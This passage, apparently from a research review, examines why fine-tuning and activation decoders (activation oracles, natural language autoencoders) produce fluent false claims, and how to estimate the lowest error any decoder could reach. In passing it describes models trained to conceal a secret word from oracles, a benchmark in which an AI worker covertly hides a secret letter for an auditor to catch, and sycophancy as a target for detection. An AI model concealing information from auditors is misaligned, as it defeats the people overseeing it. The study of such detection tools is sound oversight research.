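Their proposed fix, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts but penalizes other changes in its predictions. They first train the model for one pass on known facts only and keep a frozen copy. They then continue training on the full mixture, adding to the loss the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and the current model's. If the new facts aren't wanted, they suggest updating only the attention layers, which lets the model learn the format without storing the facts.

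| Training of Qwen 2.5-1.5B | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| No unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to about 2. Several methods that constrain the weights instead of the predictions left held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%. On Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions where facts appear only in passing, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard training and 1.7 points with self-distillation.

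### A habit of guessing, or overwritten facts

Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that training rewards the model for answering whether or not it knows the answer, so it continues to do so afterwards. The other is that the model has to store the new facts in the same weights as the old ones, which degrades the old ones.

Several of the findings fit both accounts. Dropping unknown facts from the data removes both the reward for guessing and the facts that could overwrite others. Stopping early and relabelling with "I don't know" have the same two effects.

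Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate the accounts by teaching the model which country each of a set of invented places was in, varying only the names. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the identifiers, though the model learned all the new facts in both cases. The names shouldn't have mattered if the model were only picking up a habit of answering. At 10,000 facts, they also tested names that were part real and part identifier. The loss was 2.1 points for pure identifiers and rose to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more realistic. Losses were larger for names whose activations in the model, before training, were more similar to those for real cities.

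They explain this by treating the model's memory as a store of associations between vectors. If k is the vector for a subject, learning a fact about a new subject changes the answer scores for an old one in proportion to k_new · k_old. Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece.

The experiment is strong evidence against a habit that applies to every question equally. It is weaker evidence against the kind of guess Kang and colleagues describe, which depends on what the unfamiliar questions look like. A model can easily tell Loc_fcfb46ee from Milan, so anything it learns to do with identifiers needn't spread to cities. (On the other hand, a model that has memorized every new fact has little reason left to guess.)

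Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. A greater readiness to answer does no harm on those questions, because the model knows the answers. The harm would occur on questions the model could never answer, which they don't count.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured that readiness more directly. They split the answers in an instruction dataset into individual claims and questioned the base model, Qwen 3 4B, to see which claims it could recall. They then built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. In the answers that required factual knowledge, the model knew all of the claims in one set, half in another and none in the third. Asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on known claims refused 214 times,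 the model trained on the half-and-half mixture 13 times, and the model trained on unknown claims 4 times. In the biographies they did write, 52%, 40% and 39% of the claims were correct, respectively.

A habit of guessing explains the refusals better than overwriting does. A model that had lost facts should, if anything, refuse more often, and these models had all seen the same number of refusals in training. The half-and-half mixture did nearly as much damage as the set with no known claims, so a training set can teach the habit even if only half of it is unsupported. However, Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model and one dataset, and the answers with only unknown claims were somewhat shorter. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that standard training on new knowledge doesn't update a model's sense of what it knows and can severely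 damage it.

"Overwritten" may also be too strong a word for what happens to the old facts. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions, and its score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%. They examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but now got wrong. In 77% of them, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format, and adding four worked examples to the prompt restored correct answers to 90% of the 300. They didn't select training facts that the model didn't know, so the result doesn't explain the losses in the other experiments. But it does show that a fall in accuracy alone can't establish that a fact has gone. Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference may sometimes damage recall while leaving the fact itself in place.

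Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about others. When all the training answers for one attribute, such as people's university subjects, were unknown to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even though it had already learned the facts in the test. Its attention to the person's name also fell. When training ended with known facts, amounting to 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained on known facts throughout. This suggests that training on unknown answers had not erased the facts about the people in the test, because the known facts were about different people and could hardly have restored them.

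It is less clear whether lost attention is the cause. A penalty on changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors, but on real-world questions it reduced them even though attention to the names fell further. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention hardly changed in their models during fine-tuning. They also reproduced the collapse in a small network with no attention layers, which supports overwriting as the cause.

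Interference and learned guessing together best explain the evidence. Interference accounts for most of the new errors on facts the model used to know, especially when the new subjects resemble the old ones, while learned guessing leads models to answer questions they never knew the answers to.

### Which account applies to activation decoders

Learned guessing carries over more directly to decoders, because the argument for the blind guess doesn't depend on where the missing information should have been. If the activation doesn't encode the year of a purge, the decoder is in the same position as a model that never learned it. The decoder is worse off in one respect, because memorizing labels doesn't help it with new activations, while a question-answering model can memorize a missing fact and use it whenever the question comes up again.

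This affects which remedies are likely to work. Stopping early protected PaLM 2-S because it had not yet memorized the unknown facts. But Zucchet and colleagues' models learned the base rates before any individual facts, so a decoder stopped early may already produce fluent guesses. Updating only the attention layers has the same weakness, since it prevents memorization but still teaches the model to answer in the format of the labels. Self-distillation is even less suitable, because it protects old knowledge while the model learns over 90% of the unknown answers, and a decoder should not produce unsupported answers at all. Removing such answers from the training targets should help under either explanation.

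Overwriting could still do damage if the decoder memorizes answers. For example, it might memorize "1519" for one activation about a Korean purge. Activations from similar texts probably point in similar directions, so by Kaplan and colleagues' reasoning, the decoder's answers for those activations would also shift towards 1519, even where the activation clearly encodes 1545. A decoder that starts as a language model could also lose some of the general knowledge it needs to interpret activations. No experiment in this group tests either possibility.

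The comparison with question answering is imperfect for two reasons. First, an unfamiliar name in a question is a cue that the model may not know the answer, but an activation that lacks a detail may look just like one that has it. In that case, even correctly placed "I don't know" labels would look random to the decoder, and Kang and colleagues' experiment suggests it would then abstain no more often where the detail is missing than where it is present. Second, a decoder can ignore the activation and still answer plausibly from the question. The nearest parallel may be the loss of attention to names that Dang and colleagues observed, which was worst when every training answer for an attribute was unknown and milder when some known answers remained. If the same holds for an activation oracle, bad labels would do more harm when they cover a whole type of question, because its answer is never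 recoverable, than when the same number are spread over several types.

Some evidence also comes from models that answer from retrieved documents, where the missing information belongs in the input. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thulke and others, who removed training examples whose answers weren't faithful to the documents. The models' answers then became more faithful to the documents they were given.

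## Evidence from decoders trained to describe activations

Activation decoders also give fluent, specific answers that are false, and in 2026 several research groups measured how often. Finding the cause of a false answer is harder than in question answering, where an experimenter can test beforehand whether a model has learned a fact. Nobody has a list of what an activation contains, so a false answer alone doesn't show whether the information was absent, inaccessible or not reported.

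### Oracles asked about things they may be unable to read

In the arithmetic test, the target model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The oracle that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen 3 32B kept answering "10" and "12", whether it received activations from the whole prompt or from only the formatting tokens just before the answer. The activations came from halfway through the network, where the target model may not have worked out the answer yet, so the test can't show whether they contained an answer for the oracle to read.

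The same researchers tried the oracle on 25 pairs of problems they wrote, each with a complete version and one with missing information. One version might give a swimming pool's length and width, for example, while the other gave only its floor area. The researchers took 54 neutral fragments from the target model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", which fit either version. The target model processed each fragment after the complete problem and after the incomplete one, and the oracle received the activations over the fragment. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

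The researchers suggest that the oracle relies largely on surface cues. They may be right, but the test doesn't establish that the activations over "That means we only need to" contain information about whether the problem was complete. If they don't, no decoder could have passed, and the oracle's only error was giving an answer instead of abstaining.

In another test, the oracle had to explain why the target model was about to change course in its reasoning, at points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turning points. They also edited some of the earlier reasoning so that the model would change course at the same words but for a different reason. In 15 edited transcripts,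 whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before those words. So text inversion accounts for at least some of its successes.

Many of the oracle's failures were close to the topic. While the target model was counting circular arrangements of plates, some of them identical, the oracle started describing the letters in BANANA, a standard example for counting arrangements with repeats. An optimal decoder would do something similar if the activation carried only the information that the topic was arrangements with repeated objects, because it would fill in a common example.

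The oracle made some use of its input. It detected when the researchers had pushed the target model slightly towards a pirate persona, even though the push hardly changed the model's text. On 15 four-option questions about changes of course, it scored 66%, against 47% for a language model that saw only the words at those positions, a difference of about three questions. As *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* notes, the researchers think multiple-choice and yes/no formats give more signal than free text, and they count the lack of calibration training among three fixable causes.

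A true answer may also come from the decoder's own knowledge rather than the activation. The oracle for Qwen starts as a copy of Qwen, so it already contains information about subjects that Qwen avoids, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. When the researchers asked what the target model was withholding about such subjects, the oracle sometimes gave more information with no activations than with the real ones. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues raise this problem for the whole family of methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), and Lek and colleagues cite them on this point. Karvonen and colleagues met a related difficulty in an informal check. Their oracle flagged three of fourteen details in an account of the film *Her* as doubtful. Two of those were among the three real errors, but asking the target model follow-up questions worked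 about as well.

### Which claims in NLA descriptions are false

An NLA describes an activation without being asked a question, so its mistakes can't come from a question's wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and check them against the text. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, such as "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records", 28% of claims that named an entity, and 24% of claims about details, such as alleged quotations.

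Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's output included the false claim that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean name of the Annals. One would expect this pattern if an activation encodes the text's general theme and the verbalizer guesses the details. The pattern doesn't prove this, because a guess about a theme is more likely to be right than a guess about a detail even when the decoder has no information about the text.

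Repetition across neighbouring tokens is a better clue to whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. Information about the text tends to persist from token to token, so it recurs in the descriptions more often than randomly sampled details do. The researchers read descriptions for their themes and give a specific claim more weight if it recurs. However, false claims caused by a bias that affects every position would also recur.

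Lek and colleagues found higher rates in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, where between 76% and 93% of the claims about the text were unsupported or contradicted by it. These claims took up more than half of each description on average. The descriptions were still informative. A language model given only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time.

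One of their examples shows how both can be true. The source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA's description gave three conflicting real names, all wrong: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. But a reader would still learn that the text gives someone's real name, and the last two names look like failed attempts at "Grizzell".

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports another sign that unreliable descriptions can be useful. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the request, Qwen guessed more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

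All the false-claim rates are only a rough measure of confabulation, because they compare descriptions with the text and not with the activation. A model reading about Korean royal records may well represent the Annals by name, even if the text never names them. A description that mentions the Annals would then be false of the text but a fair reading of the activation. A verbalizer may also guess a detail that is in the text but not in the activation, and that guess would be counted as correct. The rates also don't cover claims about what the target model is thinking, which are usually the ones people want to check.

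### Whether reconstruction training adds false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. They take this as a sign that training for reconstruction probably doesn't encourage confabulation directly. They had some reason to expect the rate to fall, because deleting a single true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the difference was noisy.

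Results on smaller models look worse. Lek and colleagues cite a July 2026 study of how NLAs depend on their warm start, which used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. Claude Opus 4.8, told to be lenient, scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the text. The average score fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning.

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and report that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the confabulation index also counts writing defects, such as repetition or unfinished sentences. The index averages the number of defects and the share of unsupported claims, each relative to its starting value. Most of its rise came from the defects, which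 increased by 0.7 to 1.0 per description from a starting level below 1. The share of unsupported claims rose by no more than about 11 percentage points, from roughly 70%. In addition, any two quantities that both rise during training will be strongly correlated, whatever the reason.

Bazzani and Mossing, by contrast, report that all their evaluations, including the accuracy of claims about the text, improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B.

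These studies differ in the target model, the judge, the model that wrote the warm-start summaries and the length of the descriptions (up to about 500 tokens for Anthropic's Claude models, 150 for the others). Any of these differences could explain why the results disagree. But the evidence shows that better reconstruction does not reliably make descriptions more truthful. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the one in the warm-start study (0.61 versus 0.70), yet its descriptions were far more accurate.

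### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

The warm-start study tested this directly. Its researchers told Claude to write summaries in which every statement was related to the text but false, then trained an NLA on them. For an advertisement about textile art from Latin America, Claude's summary claimed that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on normal summaries. By the end of reinforcement learning it had almost caught up, at 0.68 against 0.70, but 99.3% of its claims were still false.

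The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a small amount of accurate information is enough to reconstruct much of the activation. Even when Claude was told to make everything up, it nearly always quoted the final word of the snippet correctly, and the last paragraph of a description, which concerns the final token, contributes most to the reconstruction. An NLA trained on only the last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing found that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached 0.64.

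The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If texts about exercise tend to produce one kind of wrong statement and texts about cookery another, the reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which topic. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, descriptions that mislead a human reader can still produce a high FVE.

Training did remove falsehoods that didn't help the reconstructor. In a different run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information and uses up some of the 150 tokens. By the same reasoning, the false details that survive training probably help the reconstructor.

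In support of this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE fell substantially when they rewrote descriptions to be coherent, which included removing contradictory claims. Contradictory claims can't all be true, so some false ones may have been improving reconstruction. If a verbalizer can't determine whether a name is Gellell or Ellzell, including both can help because the reconstructor can then produce an activation between the two.

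### What the reconstruction reward leaves out

Some true details in a description do not increase the usual reward, even with a perfect reconstructor. Lek and colleagues proved that the lowest average loss for a description depends only on the mean of the activations that lead to it, so a detail that does not change this mean adds no reward.

A simpler reason the reward can fail to penalize false claims, such as a wrongly named king, is that it depends on which activations lead to a description, not on what the description means in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues more generally that reconstruction tests whether a description is enough to identify an activation, and that a false description can be enough.

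Researchers found the same problem when they tested whether NLAs reveal the hidden reasoning behind mathematical answers. The NLAs' descriptions reconstructed the activations no better than one could reasonably do by making up the reasoning from the problem and the model's output.

Descriptions can also lose useful information as training continues. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, after the first 100 training steps, descriptions became less informative about the period of a book and the technique behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suspect that training replaced this information with content that helped the reconstructor more.

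### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a different task. It receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation,

x = a·h + b·ε,

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1, and has to work out which part of x is noise. A description now helps if it rules out any activation that the noisy copy leaves open.

Suppose that, of the four equally likely activations that point north, south, east and west, the true one points east, to (1, 0). In Lek and colleagues' illustration, the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the noisy copy, once rescaled, happens to land at (0.55, 0.5). Given only this copy, east has a probability of 51% and north 44%. The best estimate lies between them, with a squared error of 0.44. The description "east or west" would earn nothing under the usual reward, but here it excludes north, which raises the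 probability of east to about 95% and reduces the error to 0.008.

The verbalizer's reward adds up these errors over many noise levels:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ.

ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, E is the average over random noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8, where x is almost pure noise, to 8, where it is almost pure signal. With an ideal reconstructor, a description raises the average reward by almost exactly the amount of information it supplies about the activation. For "east or west" that is log 2 in natural units, which is 1 bit.

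Lek and colleagues compared the two rewards on the same three target models:

| Target model | Reward | Accuracy at classifying the text from its description | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Usual | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
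| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Usual | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA descriptions are about as informative as the others and contain fewer false claims, but the reason is less clear. Like the old reward, the new one depends only on how well a description predicts the activation, not directly on whether it is true, and Lek and colleagues accept that it may still reward unsupported wording. Perhaps a verbalizer that earns reward for more kinds of true information has less room in its descriptions for anything else. But Flow-NLA also scores descriptions with a slowly updated copy of the reconstructor, which the usual recipe doesn't, and Lek and colleagues mention other differences between the runs that limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

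### Weighing the possible causes

The false claims may come from supervised targets that the decoder can't recover, a reconstruction reward that doesn't penalize false details, or hints in the question.

Most of the problem with NLAs exists before the reconstruction reward has any effect. In the warm-start study, claims scored an average of 21% for truth at the end of the warm start. In Lek and colleagues' runs, the share of unsupported claims later rose by at most 11 points, which implies that about two-thirds or more were already unsupported after the warm start. Flow-NLA, which changes the reward, lowers this share to about its warm-start level or somewhat lower, but not below 61%.

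The warm-start summaries were presumably mostly accurate, because the models that wrote them could read the text. A verbalizer that is trained on accurate summaries but still writes mostly false ones is behaving as the theory predicts for targets it can't recover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such targets likely by telling Opus to "feel free to include specific - and relevant - textual examples inline". A single activation will rarely hold the exact wording of a quotation from several sentences back.

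Alternatively, the verbalizer may not have learned to read details that are in the activation. The warm-start study used only 20,000 documents, and one pass over them may be too little training. Bazzani and Mossing saw some abilities improve through most of reinforcement learning, including the ability to name a secret word that the target model had been trained to hide. Some information is therefore in the activation well before the verbalizer can report it.

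Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding accuracy, and the outcome helps to separate these two possibilities. They had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the text and with several possible continuations, and rewarded the verbalizer for claims that were specific and correct. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vaguer. One of their texts announces a Korean-language event where the winner gets Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy wrote "likely university setting". The reward favored writing "Cornell", so if the activation had held the name in a form the NLA could easily learn to read, the name should have appeared at least some of the time. One example can't settle the matter, but a general shift from false details to vague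 statements is what missing information would produce.

Adding the accuracy reward only for the last 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate, while vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. So the verbalizer could already have avoided some of its false claims without becoming much vaguer, but the ordinary reward did not train it to. This is the best evidence that the reward itself contributes to the problem. How much it contributes seems to vary by model, since the false-claim rate for Opus 4.6 stayed flat.

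Hints in the question can't explain what NLAs do, but they probably matter for oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizers into oracles on the LatentQA data and found that simply rewording a question could change evaluation scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented a theory about why users choose memorable brand names. They find such errors harder to detect than an NLA's, because the oracle can use the question to make up a plausible story. If someone asks whether the target model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a reasonable guess from the question alone, so an NLA that mentions Russian without being asked provides stronger evidence.

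The training targets may also be at fault. Bauer and colleagues suspect that LatentQA encourages guessing, and a result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how strongly behavior learned in training can persist. Before the LatentQA stage, they trained some oracles to reproduce the tokens that came before an activation. After two or three million of these examples, the oracles ignored the question in one of the evaluations and tried to reproduce the preceding tokens. We can't tell from the existing tests how much of the oracles' guessing comes from unrecoverable answers in training and how much comes from the question, because both were present every time.

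No published work appears to have trained the same activation decoder several times while varying only the share of targets that can't be recovered from its input, which would settle this question. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) may be the nearest controlled study of how oracles are trained. It uses target models fine-tuned to represent a hidden word internally, such as "leaf" or "moon", without outputting it. But it studies oracles that fail to detect particular concepts, not targets that no oracle could recover.

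An activation can't determine which falsehood Claude will invent, so nearly all the training targets for the NLA trained on false summaries were unrecoverable. Its verbalizer learned to produce specific falsehoods of its own, and reinforcement learning raised the share of its claims that were true only from 0.08% to 0.7%. However, the summaries differed from the normal ones in being false as well as unrecoverable, and nobody measured how much of the normal summaries the verbalizer could have recovered from the activations.

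A cleaner design would use labels that are each true of some text and pair a chosen share of them with activations from unrelated texts. The share of unanswerable targets could then vary from 0 to 100% without changing the wording, the number of examples or the mix of subjects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already train verbalizers on both correctly matched and randomized labels to choose how strongly to scale the activation they insert. But they use only the difference in loss between the two, and don't report what the verbalizers trained on randomized labels wrote.

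## Estimating the lowest error any decoder could reach

When a training target is a simple label, such as yes or no, existing methods can estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any predictor could reach from a given input. If a decoder is wrong 35% of the time and the Bayes error is 34%, a better decoder will hardly help, and the labels or the input have to change. If the Bayes error is 5%, a better decoder could in principle avoid most of the errors. The methods come from general machine learning, and their developers tested them on images, reviews and simulated data, not on the activations of a target model.

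### The text floor and the activation floor

Given an input x, the best answer is the most probable label, which is wrong with probability 1 − max p(y|x). The Bayes error is the average of this over all inputs:

R*(X) = E[1 − max p(y|X)].

With two labels, the lowest error any decoder could reach is the average of min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes" given X. X is everything the decoder receives, so for an activation oracle it includes the question as well as the activation.

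The same label therefore has a different Bayes error for each kind of input. We call the Bayes error given the source text the text floor, and the Bayes error given the activation the activation floor. In the example with four personas, the system prompt names the persona, so the text floor is 0. The activation floor is 0.30, because 40% of the activations are blank. By the data processing inequality, the floor can only stay the same or rise from the text to the activation:

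R*(whole text) ≤ R*(text up to the token) ≤ R*(activation).

(A low activation floor doesn't guarantee that a decoder can learn the target, because the definition allows predictors of unlimited power.)

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) contains text tasks with exactly known Bayes errors, and one of them shows how the lowest achievable error rises when the input loses detail. An AI worker gives each report a 16-letter identifier. Half the time, it hides a secret letter at a position that depends on the type of report, and otherwise all the letters are random. An auditor has to decide whether the worker hid the secret. If the auditor knows the secret letter, the only unavoidable mistakes occur when a random letter in that position happens to match it, which gives a Bayes error of ½ × 1/26, or 1.9%. If the auditor knows only which group of up to four letters contains the secret, the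 Bayes error is 7.4%, and with groups of up to eight it is 14.5%. Only the auditor's knowledge differs between the three cases. A decoder's lowest achievable error rises in the same way when an activation holds only the gist of a text.

Annotators who read the text can help estimate only the text floor, because their labels don't show how much of the text reached the activation. If fifty people read the whole review that ends "I expected to hate this film, and I was wrong" and all mark it positive, the text floor is about 0. If they read only as far as "was", they might split 30 to 20, which would put the text floor for that prefix at about 0.4.

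### Starting from label probabilities

The simplest estimator needs a probability for each example instead of a single label. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, average the smaller of the two probabilities:

estimate = (1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the probability of "yes" for example i. For three examples with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the estimate is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.27. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ)/8n) of the Bayes error. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is about 0.02. It doesn't matter how many dimensions the input has, because the calculation never uses the input.

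But the probabilities have to be accurate. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.55, and two noisy readings of it are 0.45 and 0.65. The readings average to the correct value, but the smaller of the two label probabilities is 0.45 in the first reading and 0.35 in the second, which average to 0.40 instead of 0.45. Ishida and colleagues correct this by also using which label is truly more probable for each example. In this example "yes" is more probable, so they average the readings for "no", 0.55 and 0.35, and get 0.45.

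The readings often come from several annotators per example, as the share who answered "yes". With few annotators, the share is noisy and the estimate comes out too low. For 10,000 images with about 50 annotators each, the guarantee that Ishida and colleagues gave still allowed an error of 0.557, although the Bayes error of a yes/no task can't exceed 0.5. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that on average the estimate is never too high, and that for these images it is too low by at most 0.00276. For a single example with true probability q and m annotators, the average shortfall is at most

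q(1 − q) / (m·|2q − 1|),

and never more than √(π/2m). With 50 annotators and q = 0.9, that is about 0.002. The shortfall is substantial only when q is close to one half.

More annotators don't help if they are judging the wrong input. The estimate for the same images came out higher than an existing image classifier's error rate of 0.05%, which a true Bayes error can't exceed except by chance. Ushio and colleagues explain that the original labels in effect describe the full-size images, while the annotators saw shrunken copies and were less sure. For activation decoders, the estimate is usually too low instead, because annotators see more than the decoder does.

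Ushio and colleagues can correct some distorted probabilities if each example also has one true label. Their method, isotonic calibration, sorts the examples by distorted probability and fits the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities closest to the true labels in squared error. If the distorted probabilities are in the right order, the resulting estimate of the Bayes error converges to the true value as the number of examples grows. Without that condition, even a perfectly calibrated predictor can give a wrong estimate. If half the answers are "yes" and the input always reveals which, the Bayes error is 0, but a predictor that gives every example a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and produces an estimate of 0.5. Isotonic calibration ranked among the best five of ten methods on all six real datasets tested, while a more restrictive method called beta calibration did badly on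 several.

People can't read such probabilities off an activation or estimate them from repeated activations, which almost never occur. A trained decoder's own probabilities can be a very misleading substitute, as Khandale (2026) shows in *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy*. Dividing a classifier's scores by a constant, the temperature, changes its confidence but none of its answers. One image classifier was wrong on 1.45% of test images at every temperature, but the Bayes error estimated from its probabilities ranged from 0.15% to 19%. In theory, adjusting the temperature can produce any estimate between 0 and 50%.

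Calibrating the decoder first removes this freedom, but the estimate is then the Bayes error given the decoder's score, not given the activation. Any information that the decoder failed to extract counts as missing. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on the lowest error any decoder could reach from the activation, and that error may be much lower.

Ordinary error rates are also uninformative when one answer is rare. Suppose the target model is sycophantic in 10% of conversations. One activation in five contains a warning sign, and 40% of those conversations are sycophantic, compared with 2.5% of the rest. "Not sycophantic" is the more probable answer either way, so the Bayes error is 10%, the same as without the activation. But the activation clearly helps. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the estimator to two measures that show this. One is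 the balanced error, which averages the error rates on the two kinds of case. Its lowest possible value is

E[½ min(p/θ, (1 − p)/(1 − θ))],

where θ is the overall share of "yes". In this example it is 0.17, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The other is the probability of ranking a random sycophantic case above a random honest one, which is at best 0.83 here.

With more than two labels, the estimator is the average of 1 − max p instead. Jeong, Cardone and Dytso analyze it in *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification* (2023).

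### Starting from one label per activation

Most datasets have only one label for each activation. A nearest-neighbour classifier can use such data directly. It gives a new activation the label of the most similar activation in a stored set. With unlimited data, the two activations are so close that the stored label is effectively a second random draw from the same probabilities p(y|h). The classifier is then wrong as often as a decoder that samples its answers, which is at most twice the Bayes error. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a sharper version in 1967. For M labels and a nearest-neighbour error of R₁, the inequality, as Sason and Verdú (2017) state it in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, amounts to

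R* ≤ R₁ ≤ R*(2 − R*·M/(M − 1)).

Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, use it in the form of a lower bound:

R* ≥ R₁ / (1 + √(1 − R₁·M/(M − 1))).

In the four-persona example, a revealing activation's nearest neighbour has the right label, while a blank activation's nearest neighbour is another blank, whose label is wrong three times in four. The nearest-neighbour error R₁ is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the lower bound is 0.30/(1 + √0.6), or about 0.17. The lowest error any decoder could reach is 0.30, at the top of the range.

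In the other version of the example, every activation points to a persona that is right 70% of the time. Two draws from the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) differ 48% of the time, so R₁ is 0.48. The lower bound is 0.48/(1 + 0.6) = 0.30, which equals the true floor in this version. The nearest-neighbour error alone therefore doesn't determine where in the range the floor lies.

With limited data, the upper bound still holds, since no classifier can do better than the Bayes error on average, but the lower bound may not. When the stored activations are sparse, the nearest one may be far away, which makes R₁ too high. If R₁ came out at 0.50 instead of 0.30 in the first version of the example, the formula would give a "lower bound" of 0.32, which is above the true Bayes error.

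In two of the tasks that Dai and colleagues built, the nearest-neighbour range often lay entirely above the true Bayes error, even with 4,000 examples. The problem was worst where the true error was only about 3%. Removing irrelevant details from the input, such as the number of pages in a manuscript, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Someone who trusted the lower bound would conclude that the labels were less recoverable than they are, and might throw away good training targets.

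### Starting from an entropy

A third method starts from H(Y|h), the uncertainty in bits that remains once the activation is known. Fano's inequality, which appears in *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018), relates this to the error rate e:

H(Y|h) ≤ h₂(e) + e·log₂(M − 1),

where h₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). After the best guess, two things may remain uncertain. One is whether the guess is right, which accounts for at most h₂(e) bits. The other is which of the M − 1 other labels is correct if the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time. If a lot of uncertainty remains, e can't be small.

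Sason and Verdú give an upper bound on the Bayes error, due to Hellman, Raviv and others, of half of H(Y|h). A fair coin reaches this bound exactly, with 1 bit of uncertainty and an error rate of one half.

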